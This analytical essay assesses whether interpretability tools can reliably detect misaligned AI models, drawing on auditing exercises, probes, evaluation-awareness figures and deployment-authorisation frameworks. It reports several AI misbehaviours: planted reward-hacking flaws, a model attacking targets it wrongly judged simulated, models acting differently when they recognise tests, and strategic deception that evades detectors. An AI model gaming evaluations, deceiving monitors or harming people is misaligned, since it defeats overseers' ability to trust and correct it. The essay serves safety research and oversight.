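Researchers don't have a supply of naturally misaligned models to test tools on, so they build flawed ones deliberately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one such exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. Amodei doesn't say whether those teams did better than the rest.

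Success in such an exercise may not carry over to a new model. These teams knew that something was wrong, while someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is a flaw and has to decide when to stop looking. Researchers also deliberately trained the flaw into the model, so it may be unusually distinct. A natural flaw could be spread over many behaviours that each look harmless.

A tool can also learn to detect some feature of the planted examples that a real case would lack. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

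The Mythos 5 incident is a useful comparison because nobody planted the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This doesn't look much like the secret goals that researchers usually plant, so a tool tuned to find such goals might have missed it. The report's abstract doesn't mention such a test.

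Interpretability tools have failed to transfer before. Joshi and colleagues mention a probe that detected a concept accurately, although steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. They also cite circuits that explained a behaviour on the test prompts but did not reliably explain it on others.

Researchers could estimate how much worse a tool detects unfamiliar flaws by planting several kinds of flaw and developing the tool without access to one kind. Suppose it catches 95% of the familiar kinds but only 40% of the unfamiliar kind, with a 5% false alarm rate for both. Using the lower figure, a result showing no flaw would reduce an estimated 2% risk to only 1.3%. Real incidents would make even better test cases, because researchers could check whether the tool would have given a warning.

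### The case for looking inside

Amodei argues for interpretability on the grounds that behavioural tests are weak. He compares checking a model for deceit by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but nobody should rely on them. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI. In 2025 he said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

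Amodei's best argument is that interpretability can provide evidence independent of training. Developers train a model to behave well, so good behaviour could mean that it has good aims or that it has learned what gets rewarded. Researchers normally check what a system has learned on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of its training. Amodei proposes using interpretability as the test set for alignment, so developers should avoid training a model to produce good readings or consulting the readings too often while they adjust the training.

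A simple calculation with the invented tool shows why. It misses a misaligned model 5% of the time. If a developer retrains a flagged model up to five times, and each version is still misaligned, the chance that at least one version gets a clean reading is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%,$$

assuming that the misses are independent. A developer who releases that version can truthfully report that it passed. The reader needs to know how many versions failed.

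In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei adds that understanding a model's mechanism could allow researchers to predict what it would do in situations they can't test. He compares this to opening a watch that is ticking normally and finding a part that will break next month. The comparison is good, except that a watchmaker knows what every part is for. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them, which may be enough to notice a fault but not to certify that the model will keep behaving safely.

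#### Behavioural tests are getting weaker too

It would be unfair to reject interpretability for being unreliable without comparing it with the alternatives. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The report drew on 25 expert interviews, according to its announcement, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December the institute had results from its own tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

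Interpretability can help show how much behavioural tests have weakened. Anthropic used an AI investigator with interpretability tools to review transcripts of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

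This omission is serious because the audits understate the risk if the model becomes more careful when it suspects a test, and may overstate it if the model behaves worse because it thinks no real people are involved, as Mythos 5 appeared to. The 43% also depends on whether the judge read the model's internal states correctly, so it needs the same validation as any other interpretability result.

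### One layer among several

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, once shared the hope that the field would make powerful systems reliably safe. He now thinks the most ambitious version of that hope "is probably dead", as his interviewer Robert Wiblin put it.

Nanda's case rests largely on the difficulty of proving a negative. Finding a mechanism for deception is strong evidence that a model can deceive, but failing to find one may mean only that the researchers missed it. Their tools reconstruct activations with errors, and nobody has a complete set of correct answers to check them against. Networks also seem to contain many odd rules and partly learned heuristics alongside the tidy structures that researchers tend to publish. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough, since the problem could be in the other 1%. A capable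 model might even learn to compute in ways the tools can't detect.

He thinks people who call interpretability the only reliable path apply a double standard. They see that a model can fake its behaviour and conclude that its internals must be trustworthy, although the tools for reading internals have equally serious problems. He expects that neither studying behaviour nor reading internals will be highly reliable for systems much more intelligent than people. His pessimism is mainly about research by humans, and he is less sure what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover.

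Nanda still wants more interpretability research, because an unreliable check can be useful if it fails in different cases from the others. A probe takes very little compute, so it can run on every action. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and that a probe catches 70 of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. A slower monitor that uses more compute then has to examine only about 10,000 actions, including those 70. Other checks have to catch the remaining 30, so the probe would be a poor reason to remove any of those checks.

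The interpretability company Goodfire describes probes of this kind in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking is getting a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it as intended. Goodfire reports an internal signal that "accompanies reward hacking" and says its probes can detect it in real time. A developer can use that signal as an alarm without accepting the title's claim that models *know* they are cheating, which is stronger than a probe can support.

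### Is usefulness the right test?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging interpretability methods by whether they help with a specific task. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by how accurately the SAEs reproduced activations with few features. The team now thinks it learned little from those scores about whether SAEs were useful, and much more from trying them on tasks.

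The tasks are stand-ins for a more important goal, so the team proposes choosing tasks where success would make researchers believe they had made progress on the real problem. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests met that condition, because future models will probably have the same problem. The best method was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers needed only a partial understanding of the model to show that the 0% was misleading.

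The 8% still needs checking, because steering can disrupt a model in other ways. Ruling out side effects is a core difficulty, according to the essay itself. Researchers could steer with other vectors of the same size. If misbehaviour rose just as much, the change would be weak evidence about test recognition.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues make a similar proposal for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want researchers to evaluate insights by the concrete decisions and interventions they make possible outside interpretability research. For safety, this works only if someone also checks whether the decisions were right, because a result that wrongly finds no problem also makes a decision possible.

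*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding networks. It mainly argues that several explanations often fit the same behaviour, and that a developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. For example, a steering vector that works on Sonnet 4.5 could fail on its successor without warning. The essay compares relying on a method without understanding it to fixing software by changing settings until the problem disappears.

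That is a good reason to fund the research, but the essay gives no reason to rely on it yet. According to the essay, the strongest available measures of understanding score every existing technique at exactly zero, so researchers use weaker ones. The team's newest circuits involve about half a dozen components, far fewer than the 2022 circuit for choosing between Mary and John, but they come from new models designed to have simple circuits. This doesn't show that anyone could explain an existing commercial model.

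One reader replied that even a single perfect answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would make the answer wrong. This is the same difficulty with proving a negative that Nanda raised. Task-based tests don't remove it, but they let researchers measure how often a tool misses something they planted in the model.

### Understanding a model and being justified in deploying it

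Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that even a correct account of a model's mechanism wouldn't settle whether to deploy it. They call it a fallacy to demand such an account as the deciding condition, but accept that it can be valuable evidence.

They think understanding the mechanism is unnecessary when people can check the outputs another way. If a computer verifies every step of a mathematical proof, it doesn't matter how the model found the proof. Understanding is also not enough. A lender with ten readable rules might know exactly how its system decides, but give rejected applicants no way to appeal and have no plan for withdrawing the rules if they turn out to discriminate.

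Their alternative is to authorise a particular use instead of a model in general, because abilities vary so much between tasks. In one experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve another one correctly. Konrad and colleagues would check each use for six things: a defined scope, an independent way to check outputs, monitoring, a responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. If $v_i$ is 1 when item $i$ is in place and 0 when it isn't, the result is

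$$\text{VC}_{\min} = \min(v_1, \ldots, v_6).$$

A single missing item blocks authorisation, so an excellent interpretability result can't compensate for having no monitoring.

Some people compare trusting a model without understanding its internals to trusting a surgeon. Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, and the power to revoke a licence, so they don't need a theory of the surgeon's brain. The comparison works well for a tool that reads scans, where doctors can eventually learn which readings were wrong, but less well for a model that might hide its aims. Such a model might behave well only when it detects a test, which few surgeons do, and withdrawing it after the harm is a poor safeguard if the harm is a catastrophe.

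Konrad and colleagues anticipate this objection. They agree that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to find deceptive goals, but answer that "understanding does not imply control". As evidence, they cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a 53-point gap between how well hazards could be detected from a model's internal representations and how well the model used that information in its outputs.

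The answer misses part of the objection. If a tool reliably detected deception that nobody could fix, the developer could still refuse to deploy the model. The paper also describes the 53 points in two ways, once as a gap between detection and the model's behaviour, and elsewhere as a gap between detection and correcting that behaviour. Only the second finding is directly about control.

Their main conclusion doesn't depend on that number. Evidence about a mechanism can lower the estimated chance that a model is misaligned, but a deployment decision also depends on what the model can access, who is monitoring it, and whether anyone can stop it. If the other checks can't catch a hidden goal, their own rule would mean withholding authorisation until some method can, and that method might be interpretability.

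### Questions for someone reviewing a safety case

People who make deployment decisions rarely have time to repeat interpretability experiments. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers record what they don't understand and whether it matters. They also want safety cases to identify simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. The claim "This is the deception feature" is one such simplification. It might be true enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for approving a model for deployment. The researchers tried their method on a fictional robotics company and haven't yet tested it on decision-makers' actual understanding.

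For an interpretability result, a reviewer could start with these questions:

1. Would the result have appeared if the model were unsafe? Some saliency maps and SAE scores barely changed when researchers randomised the network.
2. How often does this tool, on its own, catch known flaws and wrongly flag sound models? Anthropic's auditing exercises mostly didn't separate interpretability from other methods.
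3. Does the cited source contain a relevant test? The survey that called a medical KAN interpretable cited a paper that hadn't measured whether doctors understood it.
4. Does the wording go further than the experiment? Papers have used "encodes" when they had shown only that a probe could read something.
5. Did training put pressure on what the tool reads, and how many versions failed first? Anthropic had to revise its account of training pressure on written reasoning after METR asked for details.
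6. Would the decision be different without this result? Developers seldom say.

A system card might include the sentence "No deception features were active during our evaluations, and prior work shows that these features reliably indicate deceptive intent."

An unsafe model could easily have produced this result. The researchers may not have labelled the relevant features. The model might also have recognised the evaluations and behaved honestly during them, in which case the features were inactive because it wasn't deceiving anyone.

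Suppose the reviewer then opens the prior work and finds that the features were more active when researchers told an older model to lie about simple facts. This is a real test and supports the claim somewhat, but it concerns lying on instruction, and "reliably indicate deceptive intent" goes well beyond that. The card also omits the rates of missed cases and false alarms, whether anyone used the features to guide training, and whether the company would have released the model anyway.

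A more accurate version would be: "We monitored 40 features that were more active when an older model followed instructions to lie. None was active in 500 test conversations. We don't know whether they become active when this model hides a goal, and we would have released the model even without this result." A reviewer whose initial estimate was 2% would have little reason to change it much.
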